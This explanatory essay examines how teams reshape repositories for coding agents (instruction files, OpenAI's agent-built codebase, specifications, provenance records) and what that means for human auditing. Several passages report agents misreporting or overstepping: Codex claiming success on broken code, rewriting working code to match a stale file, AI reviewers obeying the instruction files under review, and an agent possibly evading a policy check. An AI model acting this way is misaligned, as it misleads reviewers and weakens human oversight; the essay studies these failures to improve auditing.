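# Reshaping software for AI agents: does it help or hurt human auditing?

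## What is changed for agents, and what a human audit needs

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, is an AI model that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself to finish a software task. Teams that use these agents have begun to reshape their projects around them. They write instruction files for the agent, move documents and plans to where it can read them, rearrange the code, add automatic checks and relax the rules on who must approve a change. Developers often call this work harness engineering. The harness is the set of tools, documents and control loops that surround the model.

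Reshaping can affect how well the agent performs, how many errors reach the software's users, and how well a person can find out what the code does and why. People tend to conflate these three effects. Zaninotto (2026), in *The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026*, reviewed 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications and concluded that agents' success rate is about the only thing anyone has measured properly. In a comparison Zaninotto cites, one model attempted the same 25 tasks in eight harnesses, and its success rate ranged from 68% to 88%, a difference of five tasks. Those percentages don't show whether a person would have spotted what went wrong in the failures.

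### How a change gets into a project

A repository holds a project's code, its documents and the history of its changes. Programmers usually manage it with Git, an open-source program that tracks changes in text files. When someone saves a set of changes, Git creates a commit, which has a unique ID and records who made the changes and when. A diff lists the lines that a change adds and removes. According to GitHub's glossary, Git's "blame" feature shows the last modification to each line of a file, so a programmer can trace a bug to the commit that led to it.

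In an invented example, an online shop gives 10% off orders above £100, and a customer complains that an order of exactly £100 got no discount. A programmer changes one symbol, from "greater than" to "greater than or equal to", and opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can check before it is merged into the main version of the code. The diff shows one line removed and one line added. A continuous integration service then runs the project's automatic checks on the proposal. Some are tests, which run the program and compare the result with the expected one, here £90 for a £100 order. Others are linters, which check the code against fixed rules without running it. A linter might flag a badly formed name, or screen code that accesses the database directly. Finally, a colleague reads the diff and approves it or asks for changes. A team can make any of these steps a merge gate, so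 that the hosting service blocks the merge until the checks pass or the colleague approves.

Automatic checks leave gaps. Wheeler (2014), in *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, calculates that a trivial program that adds two 64-bit integers has 2<sup>128</sup> possible inputs, which would take 13.5 sextillion years to try, so tests can cover only a sample. Tools that do not run the program can consider many inputs at once, but most rely on rules of thumb and miss faults. In the shop's case, neither kind of check can establish whether the owner wanted the discount to begin at £100. The reason for the change is not in the diff, so the reviewer has to get it from the pull request description, a document, or the person who asked for the change.

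### What an agent has to work from

A coding agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. A program on the developer's computer builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools the model may use, a description of the folders it may write to, the contents of any instruction files, the name of the current folder and the developer's request. The program sends the prompt to the model, which replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If the model requests a command, the program runs it, adds the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. This can go on for hundreds of rounds, until the model replies with a final message.

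Codex keeps every request stateless, so it must send the whole conversation again each time. The model works only from its training and the prompt. Every model also has a context window, the largest number of tokens (units of text, about a short word each) that one call can use. When a conversation grows past a threshold, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. This version includes an encrypted item that preserves information from the conversation for the model, but a person who reads the log afterwards cannot decrypt it.

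An explanation that a senior engineer gave in a meeting does not reach the model unless somebody wrote it down where the agent can open it. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) states that whatever the agent cannot access in its context "effectively doesn't exist" for it, including Google Docs, chat threads and people's unwritten knowledge. Teams can connect an agent to other systems, but a file in the repository has a version history and sits next to the code it describes. Most reshaping begins with moving knowledge into the repository.

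Some developers are not worried by these changes. In *Optimizing Your Codebase for AI Coding Agents*, Gustafson describes reading the log of an agent that had struggled with a task Gustafson had wrongly thought straightforward. The agent had spent roughly 40% of its time working out which of several conflicting documents to trust, and more than 15 minutes deciding whether to process test data that the instructions did not mention. Gustafson merged the documents into one guide, wrote short validation scripts and explained the odd cases. Gustafson expected this to cut token use by about 75%, and reports that early testing supports the estimate. Gustafson argues that people benefit just as much, because the changes only make implicit knowledge explicit, and calls this "just good engineering". That seems right for contradictory instructions, but the savings are in the agent's time and tokens,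 and Gustafson did not measure whether people found their way around any faster. The argument also does not cover changes that go beyond clearer documentation, such as a rule that lets code merge unread.

### What an auditor needs

Auditability is how easily a person who did not write a change can find out what it does, why it was made and whether it is wrong. It is a property of the code and the records around it, whereas an audit is the act of examining them. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) makes the same distinction for AI systems in general. It describes auditability as the features and processes that make auditing possible, and auditing as the structured comparison of a system's behaviour with a standard.

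Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) develop this idea furthest in *Auditable Agents*. Their goal is accountability, which means that someone can determine whether a system followed the rules and who was responsible if it did not. Auditability is the property that makes this possible. They say an auditor must be able to establish what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence is trustworthy. In one of their examples, an agent reads customer records and then sends an email. The log includes both actions but omits that the agent first tried to send a different email, that a policy check blocked it, and that a person approved a reworded second attempt. From this log alone, an auditor cannot tell whether the run was clean or the agent succeeded in getting around the policy.

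They also allow three outcomes when checking a rule: the system complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to tell. One missing field is enough to cause the third outcome, however many events the log holds. The same problem can arise with code. Suppose a company requires a person to read every change to its payment code, but its repository records who pressed the merge button and not whether anyone opened the diff. No later audit can establish whether the team followed the rule.

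*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise asks that authorised parties be able to reconstruct and verify what an agent did, and that the logs include the plans the agent rejected. Both frameworks deal with an agent's actions in the world, where the usual problem is a missing record. Code is somewhat different because Git keeps every line that a commit changed, so there is nearly always a record of what changed. The reasons for the change tend to be missing, and the reader runs short of time.

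Practitioners complain about this. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), a study of what practitioners have written on the subject, one developer says AI-generated code is harder to review partly because "you're reconstructing intent" instead of checking the code against an intent already known. Others in the study say that polished, idiomatic-looking code lowers the reader's guard. *AuditCoder* (2026) cites a survey by the company Sonar in which a minority of respondents (38%) found AI-generated code more demanding to review than code from colleagues. The 239 practitioners surveyed in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) put independent reasoning ahead of tests and explanations as grounds for approving an AI-authored pull request. They also wanted a clear statement of who owns the change and where the code came from. These are reports of what reviewers value, which may differ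 from what they do under time pressure.

In *The Coming Loop*, the developer Armin Ronacher (2026) sets a stricter standard. He wants to be able to explain under pressure what a system does without first asking an AI. This matters for audits because an auditor who understands the code only through an agent's summary has audited only the summary. Ronacher admits he does not know whether this wish will last another few years.

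### Code that people could audit and code that they do audit

Code can be public for years and still contain a serious fault. Heartbleed, which Wheeler examines, was a flaw in OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the traffic on the web. The code failed to validate an incoming message properly, so an attacker could make the server read past the end of a block of memory. One intrusion that began with Heartbleed compromised the data of an estimated 4.5 million patients. People and tools were looking for this well-known type of fault but missed this one, which took only a few lines to repair.

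Most of the tools could not have found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL. Wheeler attributes this to the complexity of OpenSSL's code, which has several levels of indirection, and recommends simpler code to help both tools and people. Ordinary tests were also of little use, because programmers mostly write them for correct input and attackers send incorrect input. Measuring how much of the code the tests ran would not have helped either, since the flaw was a missing check and coverage tools cannot detect missing code. A team at Google found the flaw by reviewing the source code, at about the same time as engineers at the Finnish company Codenomicon found it with a tool that sends malformed input. Human review could therefore catch the flaw, but OpenSSL had only one person working on it full-time.

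However, the amount of code that people or tools have checked is a poor guide to how many errors they would catch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes flaws that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview found in widely used software, including some that had survived decades of human review. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, which many programs use to encode and decode video, in a line that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem.

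### OpenAI's agent-built repository

The fullest public account of a repository built around agents comes from OpenAI. In late August 2025, a team there started an empty repository with the rule that no person would write any of the code. Lopopolo reports that five months later, Codex had produced about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. That is about 670 lines of the finished repository per pull request. Codex wrote the product, its tests, documentation and release tooling, and the scripts that manage the repository. Three engineers directed the work at first, and seven by the end. The product, an internal beta, had hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. Lopopolo estimates that writing it by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

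The pace was 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that it later reached 70 per engineer per week, but gives the starting point as 3.5 per week. That starting figure is probably a mistake, since Lopopolo repeated the daily figure in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*. If so, the pace rose about fourfold, assuming a five-day week, rather than twentyfold.

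Early progress was slow. When the agent failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex add that to the repository. Most of the repository's unusual structure came from this habit. They first tried one big AGENTS.md, a file of instructions the agent reads before working. It crowded out the task and the code, went stale, and could not be checked by a program. They replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that serves as a map to a directory called docs. The directory contains design documents marked with their verification status, product specifications, a description of the database, reference texts on outside libraries, and a file that grades each part of the product for quality. Complex work also has execution plans with logs of progress and decisions, and completed plans stay in the repository beside the active ones. Linters check that the documents are current and correctly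 linked. A recurring agent looks for pages that no longer match the code and opens pull requests to fix them.

The code has an equally strict order. Each business area is divided into a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and code may depend on other layers in only one direction. Login, feature switches and other shared concerns enter through a single interface. Custom linters, also written by Codex, enforce this order along with rules on naming, logging and file size. Their error messages explain how to fix the problem, because the messages end up in the agent's prompt. Lopopolo grants that people might find such rules pedantic. He told Latent Space that the repository has about 500 packages, far more than a team of seven would normally want.

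Codex copies the patterns it finds, including bad ones. For a while the team spent every Friday, a fifth of its week, cleaning up what it called "AI slop". It then wrote its preferences down as "golden principles", and background agents now scan for code that departs from them and open pull requests with fixes. Most of these merge automatically and take a person less than a minute to review, which is enough time to see that a change looks harmless.

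The team has few merge gates. When a test fails intermittently, they often deal with it in a follow-up run rather than hold up the merge. Lopopolo argues that where agents produce far more than people can attend to, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a project with low throughput. His argument holds for errors that somebody notices soon, but it is weaker for a fault like Heartbleed, which went unnoticed for years.

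Lopopolo says the repository is "optimized first for Codex's legibility". The code does not always match human taste, but it is good enough if it is correct, maintainable and legible to future runs of the agent. Agents do almost all of the pull request review, and human review is optional. In the interview with Latent Space, he said that people do most of the remaining review after the merge, on a sample, much as the head of a 500-person organisation would. A person still has to approve a quick trial of the app before each release.

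An anecdote from the same interview illustrates legibility to agents. An engineer built a polished tool for viewing the app's performance data. Lopopolo thought this was a mistake, because Codex could have read the raw data and given the answer in five minutes, and the tool only kept a person in the loop. He does want evidence that people can judge, and the agents attach a video of the running app to their pull requests. The video helps a reviewer check the app's behaviour but is not much help in checking its code.

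The clearest testimony on human understanding also comes from Lopopolo, who has an incentive to present the project well. He says he has "lost track very often" of the state of the code. A colleague once replaced the connection Codex used to operate the app, and Lopopolo did not know, even though he was using it. The team meets for 45 minutes every day, largely to share knowledge of the system's current state.

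In *Harness Engineering*, an early response from the consultancy Thoughtworks, Böckeler (2026) finds that the measures all serve internal quality and maintainability, and that Lopopolo does not explain how the team verifies that the product does what it should. This is slightly unfair, since Lopopolo does describe agents that reproduce bugs, operate the app and confirm their repairs. But he does not report how many errors people caught or how many reached users. Böckeler also points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Lopopolo warns against assuming that the results carry over to other repositories without similar investment, and does not know how coherent the architecture will remain over years.

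### Counting the errors that get through

A short formula helps to keep the effects of such changes apart. The number of errors that escape to users is roughly

N × p × (1 − c) × (1 − r × d)

where N is the number of changes, p the share of changes that contain an error, c the share of errors that automated checks catch, r the share of changes that people read, and d the chance that a reader catches the error in a change that has one. N × p errors enter the code, and the automated checks leave a fraction 1 − c of them. A person stops one of the survivors only by reading that change and also noticing the fault, which happens with probability r × d.

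The numbers below are invented. They describe a team before and after it reshapes its repository for agents.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes (N) | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Share with an error (p) | 5% | 4% |
| Automated checks catch (c) | 60% | 80% |
| Changes people read (r) | 90% | 30% |
| Reader catches the error (d) | 50% | 50% |
| Errors written | 50 | 120 |
| Left after automated checks | 20 | 24 |
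| Caught by people | 9 | 3.6 |
| Escaped | 11 | about 20 |

The second team has improved by the usual engineering measures. It ships three times as many changes, a smaller share of them contain errors, its checks are better, and the number of errors that reach users has fallen from 11 to about 7 per thousand changes. But because it ships so many more changes, its users still encounter nearly twice as many errors in total. People now catch 15% of the errors that get past the checks, down from 45%.

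The team reads 900 changes in both periods, which is presumably all it has time for, but it now finds an error in one of every 250 changes it reads, down from one in every 100. Even if people read all 3,000 changes, 12 errors would still escape, compared with 11 before. If the team still read only 900, the automated checks would have to catch about 89% of errors, instead of 80%, to bring the number that escape back to 11.

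In the formula, auditability mainly affects d, and to some extent r, since a team can read more changes if each takes less time. Reshaping may raise d if it gives the reader a plain statement of intent, but it may lower d and can also raise c if it fills the repository with code that suits only the agent. The formula omits how serious an error is and how long people take to understand the code after something breaks. For OpenAI's repository, the public record gives N and suggests a low r before merging, but it has no values for p, c or d.

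The multiplication assumes that the checks are independent, so that an error the tests miss is no harder for a reader to see than any other, and the changes people read are as likely to contain errors as those they skip. *A model and sensitivity analysis of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) uses the same reasoning, in which a fault escapes when every technique misses it, and warns that analysts often ignore the dependence between techniques. Dependence can raise or lower the number of errors that escape. If the errors that survive the checks are the subtle ones, and readers catch only 20% of them, about 16 escape before the change and between 22 and 23 after it. If instead the team chooses what to read well, so that the 30% of changes it reads contain 80% of the surviving errors, only about 14 escape after the change, with no extra reading. Independence is hardest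 to assume in OpenAI's repository, where Codex writes the product code, the tests and the linters and does most of the reviewing, so a misunderstanding in one may well recur in the others.

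## Instruction files written for agents

Researchers call an instruction file such as AGENTS.md a context file. OpenAI's team settled on a short one that mostly points to other documents, but many projects put the instructions in the file itself. The usual names are AGENTS.md, an open format that several companies' agents support, and CLAUDE.md, the equivalent for Anthropic's Claude Code. The first commit to the AGENTS.md format was in August 2025, according to the project page for the Agentic AI Foundation's *AGENTS.md*. By October 2026, Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, had found one or both files in 26.3% of 22,854 popular, active GitHub repositories.

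### How an agent finds and follows the file

The program that runs the agent looks for the file by name, and a large repository can hold several. According to the AGENTS.md website, the agent gives precedence to the nearest one in the directory tree, so each part of a project can have its own rules. OpenAI's main repository had 88 of these files by the site's count. A developer can also keep a personal file on their own computer that applies to every project they open. That file is not in the repository, so a colleague who reviews the resulting pull request cannot see all the instructions the agent was given.

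Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, describe how two agents add instruction files to the model's prompt. Claude Code places the personal file and the project's file directly after Anthropic's general instructions, under a notice that they "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex delivers them in the same kind of message without the notice. The model sees the project's code only as tool output, after the agent has opened a file. Companies train their models to rank tool output below instructions so that a stray command in a web page cannot redirect the agent. In practice, an instruction file therefore outranks the code it describes.

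Documents that the context file only mentions have less influence on the agent. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026) warns that an agent may ignore a document if the file gives only its path, or load a long one it does not need. It recommends adding a short note on what each document contains and when to read it.

Agents follow most, but not all, of the instructions they are given. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined one rule that a program can check, which is to indent code by four spaces. In one repository, 61% of the lines Claude Code added broke the rule before the team wrote it down, and 11% did afterwards. In another, the share for GitHub Copilot fell from 20% to 8%. Two repositories are too few to prove that the written rule caused the change. But some lines still broke it, so reviewers have reason not to assume that an agent followed a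 rule just because it was in the file.

### What the files contain

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 context files from 1,925 repositories and sorted the contents of 332 of them by hand into 16 types of instruction. Most files cover how to get code to work. Testing appears in 75.9% of them, implementation details such as coding style in 70.8%, architecture in 68.1%, and build and run commands in 63.0%. Only 14.8% cover security and 14.5% cover performance.

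Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues point out that a project may deal with security elsewhere, such as through scanning tools or its usual code review. But a reviewer who consults the context file will usually find standards for naming and testing and none for the most damaging faults. A written requirement to check the length of every incoming message would at least have given OpenSSL's reviewers something specific to look for.

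Zarzycki split the files in the October census into 341,852 statements, using AI models for most of the sorting. On average, about 53% of a repository's statements are rules, 30% describe the project, and the rest are references such as commands and links. About 74% of the instructions give no reason, and only about one repository in nine cites an incident or other evidence for any of them. Without the reason for a rule, an agent can still obey it, but a reviewer has a harder time deciding whether an exception is safe or whether the rule still applies.

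Rules and descriptions are also hard to tell apart. "Use print() for progress messages" is phrased as a command, but often the person who wrote it was just describing the code as it was that day.

### Tests of the effect on agents

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured how often four pairings of agent and model solved real programming tasks with code that passed every test. They took 300 tasks from well-known Python projects that had no context files, and built another 138 from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written one. Each pairing attempted each task once without a context file and once with an AI-generated one. On the 138 tasks, it also tried the developers' own file.

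The generated files lowered the average success rate by 0.5% on the well-known projects and 2% on the others, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). The average cost of running the model rose by 20% and 23% with the generated files, and by up to 19% with the developers' files.

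The agents did act on the instructions. With a context file, they ran more tests and searched and read more of the repository. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never when it did not. The companies that make the agents recommend including an overview of the repository's layout, but these overviews did not help the agents reach the relevant files in fewer steps. Gloaguen and colleagues conclude that developers should leave out generated context files for now and write down only what the README does not already cover.

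*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that Codex finished faster and produced fewer output tokens when it had a project's AGENTS.md. The researchers took 124 merged pull requests of at most 100 changed lines each, from 10 repositories, and restored the code to its state just before each change. Codex then attempted each change from a task description, once with the file and once without it. With the file, median running time fell by 28.64%, from 98.6 to 70.3 seconds, and median output tokens fell by 16.58%, from 2,925 to 2,440. The researchers did not evaluate whether the code was correct, but they inspected the output for 50 of the tasks to make sure that the agent had made a real attempt.

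It is not clear why one team found higher costs and the other found savings, but part of the reason is that they measured different things. Output tokens are a small part of what an agent consumes, because every step resends the whole conversation. In the runs by Lulla and colleagues, the median total number of tokens was about 1% higher with the file. Gloaguen and colleagues measured cost and the number of steps, but not time. The tasks and repositories also differed.

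Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, tested agents with no context, with the whole AGENTS.md in the prompt, and with a set of wiki pages they could open on demand. Claude Code attempted 15 tasks and Codex 17, all from three Python repositories, with three attempts per task in each condition, for a total of 288 evaluated runs. Hidden tests from the original pull requests decided whether an attempt passed.

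| | No context | Whole AGENTS.md | Wiki pages on demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, attempts passed | 53.3% | 55.6% | 55.6% |
| Codex, attempts passed | 58.8% | 56.9% | 52.9% |
| Claude Code on the opshin repository, runs of the full test suite per attempt | 3.67 | 2.44 | 1.67 |
| Claude Code on the opshin repository, minutes per attempt | 45 | 34 | 34 |

The pass rates show no measurable effect, but the experiment was small. Khatri calculates that it had only a 57% chance of detecting a true difference of 30 percentage points, and that reliably detecting a difference of 10 points would take 120 to 200 tasks. The results make a large benefit unlikely, but a modest benefit or modest harm is still possible. All three tests used models that are now at least a generation old.

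An average can also hide cases where a file harms one agent's performance. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), four agents worked in the same repositories under the same rules file. Codex's pass rate on hidden tests fell by 31.2 points, while the other three agents' rates each changed by less than 2.5. Codex had added a requirement but still reported success, so a reviewer who relied on its report would have approved broken code.

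### Why an agent can be faster without being right more often

A context file can change how long an agent runs without changing whether its code is correct, because running time depends on every step the agent takes and correctness depends only on the final code. For example, the AGENTS.md in opshin, a compiler repository, warns that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Without that warning, Claude Code kept running the whole suite. With it, the agent more often ran only the relevant tests, and its time per attempt fell by about 24%, while the quality of its code stayed much the same. Khatri found this pattern after the fact in five tasks, so it illustrates the mechanism but does not establish the size of the effect.

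The same reasoning applies to anything the agent could have found on its own, such as the command that starts the tests. The file saves the agent a search but doesn't change the result. The failed attempts usually lacked something else. Khatri examined those that came within a few tests of passing. One task, in a library for Google's Firebase service, required the program to renew a login token in advance, but the agent wrote code that tried again after a failure. The file's notes on style and architecture did not help it choose the better design.

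A context file might well change the outcome when it contains a fact missing from the code, such as the shop owner's decision that the discount begins at exactly £100. Khatri used the projects' ordinary context files and leaves open whether one written for a particular task would help. Following a rule on naming or handling passwords may also improve the code without raising the pass rate, because no test in the experiment would detect the improvement.

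### A standard for the reviewer

None of these studies measured human reviewers, so they don't show whether a context file affects how many errors people catch in the same changes or how long they take. In the formula for escaped errors, the experiments bear on p, the share of changes that contain an error, but not on d, the chance that a reader notices one. Any benefit to reviewers must therefore be inferred from how people use written rules.

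The inference is a reasonable one for a rule that is true and specific. Suppose the online shop's context file contains this line:

> Store prices as whole pence, never as decimals, because rounding once made our invoices disagree with card payments.

An agent opens a pull request that multiplies a price of 99.99 by 0.9 to apply the discount. The code looks fine, and the tests pass because they use round numbers. A reviewer who has read the line in the instruction file can see the problem at once and quote the rule in a comment, so the discussion doesn't have to be about whose taste is better. A programmer who joined last week, long after the invoices went wrong, can do the same. Knowing the reason for the rule also helps the reviewer see that a decimal is harmless on a web page that only displays the price.

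These files also give people a map of the project that they often lacked before. In *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?*, Ghimire and Damian (2026) examined context files in 3,346 open-source projects. The files made 41,090 references to folders and files, against 1,857 in the same projects' READMEs, the usual introductions for human readers. Ghimire and Damian estimate that 2.2% of the references in context files were wrong, compared with 3.5% in READMEs. Such a map helps someone reviewing a change in an unfamiliar part of the code, provided they know the file exists and think to open it.

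### When the file and the code disagree

Suppose the shop's file also contains the line "Use print() for progress messages". The team has since moved to logging, which stores each message with its time and severity, but nobody updated the file. An agent adds a feature and uses print. A reviewer who checks the change against the file finds that it complies and approves it. The next time an order fails, the message explaining why is missing from the log. A reviewer who remembers the switch to logging will object, and then has to correct both the code and the file. The programmer who joined last week sees a rule that contradicts the rest of the code and can't tell which is out of date.

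Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which an outdated context file prescribed one convention and the existing code consistently used another, then asked Claude Code and Codex to add a feature to each. The agents followed the file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code generally followed it too, but mentioned the conflict in its final message in 79 of 80 runs, which would have warned a reviewer. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80. In 20 runs, Codex also rewrote working code to match the file, removing a median of 198 lines, and the project's original tests failed in 17 of those runs.

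Xu and Wu also found a simple remedy. They added a sentence to the user's personal file telling the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each conflict. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%, all the tests passed, and both agents reported the conflicts they found in every run. For an auditor, the reports may be more useful than the change in behaviour, since they point out contradictions that might otherwise go unnoticed.

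The remedy assumes that the code is right and the file is wrong, which was true of all 40 projects. In real projects, the file is often right and the code wrong. Ghimire and Damian turned 184 rules about which parts of a program may use which into automatic checks, and confirmed that existing code broke 33 of them (18%) when the rules were written. Most of the offending code was older than the rule. Several of these rules described changes that the team had started but not finished. One team wrote in its file that MUI, a library of interface components, was forbidden and being removed, but 132 places in the code still used it at the time. An agent that always followed existing code over the file would presumably keep using MUI. Ghimire and Damian suggest marking such rules as goals and listing the known exceptions, so that people and agents can tell them from descriptions of the current code.

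Estimates of how common outdated lines are depend on what one counts. In *Context Rot in AI-Assisted Software Development*, Treude and Baltes (2026) found that 23.0% of 356 repositories had context files that referred to code that no longer existed. The error rate per reference could still be low, because one outdated reference is enough for a repository to be counted. When somebody moves or deletes code, they usually either correct the context file in the same commit or leave it wrong for a long time. Ghimire and Damian found that 39% of the references that went stale were still uncorrected at the end of the study, after a median of 59 days.

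For 24 days in 2026, one of the AGENTS.md files in OpenAI's own Codex repository contained an instruction to update a document that somebody had already deleted. That did little harm, but *Codified Context* (2026) describes a worse case in a program with a combat system. An outdated specification led an agent to write code that calculated damage through other code the project had abandoned. The new code looked correct, and the error surfaced only in testing.

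Teams don't always remove old instructions when they edit these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected 100 later changes to context files and found that 66 added instructions while only 19 removed any. They warn of "context debt", in which the file grows until people can no longer follow or maintain it.

### Who reviews the context file

A faulty line in a context file can do more damage than a faulty line of code because it can affect every change an agent makes afterwards. Context files can also carry hostile instructions. The evidence suggests that people nevertheless review these files less carefully than ordinary code.

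Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied 2,870 pull requests that changed context files or similar instructions. About 72% received no substantive comment on those instructions. In a third of the pull requests, reviewers commented only on other parts of the change. Most pull requests (69%) also changed other files, most often code, and those drew the reviewers' attention. Two-thirds only added instructions, so reviewers had no earlier wording to compare them with. The true share without proper review is probably higher, because the sample excluded pull requests without comments from anyone but the author.

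Generated text makes this lack of review more serious. In Zarzycki's census, 15.8% of repositories with context files had text matching the output of a command that writes the file automatically, and many others showed other signs of AI help. A generated file is a model's guess at how the project works. If nobody checks it, the next agent receives the guess as an instruction, and the next reviewer may take it for a decision by the team. A guess can also turn a bad habit in the code into a rule. In one pull request that Yang and colleagues examined, a person noticed that the file for the PrivateBin project described a directory missing from the repository. Somebody who knew the project less well would probably have missed the error.

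When people did comment on the substance, they mostly asked for missing information or corrected false statements. AI reviewers mostly raised spelling, formatting and inconsistencies. Yang and colleagues then gave three AI reviewers the full repositories, and they found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the 1,912 concerns that people had raised and the researchers had verified. This test is severe because it gives no credit for valid points that the original human reviewers had not made, and a second person might also have scored low. A problem specific to these files is that an agent reviewing one may load it as its own instructions, and in several cases the reviewer obeyed the rules it was supposed to be judging.

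Most of the practical proposals make somebody responsible for the files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues suggest that projects use CODEOWNERS, a GitHub feature that assigns named people to approve changes to particular files. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) recommends listing reviewers in the context file itself, along with the events that should prompt a check, such as a new build command or a mistake by an agent. Teams can also turn some rules into linters. Ghimire and Damian suggest checking each new rule against the code as soon as somebody writes the rule, since nearly all the broken rules they confirmed had been broken from the first day.

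## Plans, specifications and records of who wrote what

A context file holds rules for every task, so it seldom explains why somebody made a particular change. To explain individual changes, teams have begun to keep a specification or plan written before the change, a log of decisions made during it, and a record of which agent, prompt and session produced which lines.

### Intent debt

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses the term intent debt for the loss that builds up when nobody writes down a system's goals, constraints and rationale. Technical debt lies in messy code, and cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding. Storey describes a team of students whose product stalled in week eight of a course, when simple changes kept breaking unexpected parts. The students first blamed messy code, but later found that none of them could explain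 why they had made certain design decisions, and they had not written the reasons down.

A programmer can tidy messy code years later because the code is still there. Storey argues that people should record the reasons for a decision when they make it, because recovering them later is difficult and sometimes impossible. In interviews for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 16 of 20 practitioners had trouble recovering the rationale behind AI-generated code, and seven of those 16 blamed missing comments or documentation. All 20 said that AI had made changes they had not requested, and there may never have been a human reason for those changes.

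Unless it crashes, code is wrong only if it doesn't do what somebody wanted. A written reason gives the auditor something to compare the code with, and usually some facts to check. Storey offers an argument rather than measurements, though, and acknowledges that some practitioners think a team can reconstruct whatever it needs to know. That is plausible for a well-named function, but much less so for a single number, which could have been chosen for many reasons.

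### Specifications and plans

A specification describes what the software should do, and a plan describes how the agent will build it. In spec-driven development, as *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) defines it, the specification is the source of truth and the code derives from it. The developer typically describes a feature, the agent asks questions and drafts a specification, and the developer corrects the draft. The agent then writes a plan and a list of tasks, followed by the code and its tests. GitHub's Spec Kit, Amazon's Kiro and the open-source OpenSpec supply templates for this process.

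Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, found 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, although one app-generating account had created 13,749 of those repositories. They examined 266 active, popular repositories more closely and interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom make tools for spec-driven development. The tool makers mostly want specifications to leave out implementation detail, but an estimated 77.6% of the files contain some. These details are often function names or library versions, which go out of date when somebody reorganises the code.

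OpenSpec gives each change its own specification, merges it into a lasting description of the feature, and then archives it. An auditor can look up both the feature's current intended behaviour and its history. But Agarwal and colleagues report that most archived records are agents' descriptions of what changed, with no explanation of why, so such an archive may add little to the diff.

Teams seem to keep plans less often. *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools* (Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues, 2026) searched 36,710 repositories and found 85 plans in 10 of them, with 66 in one repository. Nobody revised 78 of the plans after the commit that added them. The search covered only three tool-specific folders, so it would have missed plans in a general documents folder, where OpenAI's team keeps its own.

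### Decision logs

Michael Nygard introduced the architecture decision record in 2011, long before AI agents wrote software. Each record gives the context, the decision, the alternatives considered and the consequences. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping these records in a file called DECISIONS.md, because code and tests can't show why a goal was implemented in a particular way. *Lore* (2026) proposes putting constraints and rejected alternatives in the commit message instead. A reader puzzled by a line could then run Git's blame command to find the commit that explains it.

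Records of rejected alternatives are especially useful to an auditor because the final diff doesn't show them. Without these records, a later agent may also propose the same bad idea again. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) describes a prototype that links each user need to the relevant decisions, code and tests. AI suggests new links and flags existing ones that may be out of date, while people decide which links matter and verify them.

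### Records of which agent wrote which lines

Git's blame command cannot show whether a person or an AI changed a line, as Thoughtworks' *Agent Trace* (2026) points out. Several new formats are meant to record this. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026), a draft specification from the maker of the code editor, defines a small record for each contribution. For every file, the record lists the conversations that produced it, the lines each produced, and whether the contributor was a human, an AI or a mixture. It can also name the model and link to the conversation. To trace a line, a reader finds the commit that last touched it, opens that commit's record, finds the line's range and follows the link.

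The link and the model's name are optional. The shortest valid example in Cursor's specification records little more than that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file, which doesn't help someone trying to find out why the code was written. The draft also leaves open where to store the records and what should happen to them when a developer rewrites the project's history.

Two tools store records of agents' work differently. According to Entire's *Checkpoints*, Entire adds an ID to the commit message and saves the session log on a separate branch of the repository. Scarlett (2026) reports that the saved data includes the code, the transcript, the developer's prompts, the token use and a line-by-line attribution. After each edit, Git AI, which is now part of OpenAI, records the lines an agent has just written. When the developer commits, Git AI attaches a note that maps ranges of lines to sessions,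 but the transcripts stay outside Git.

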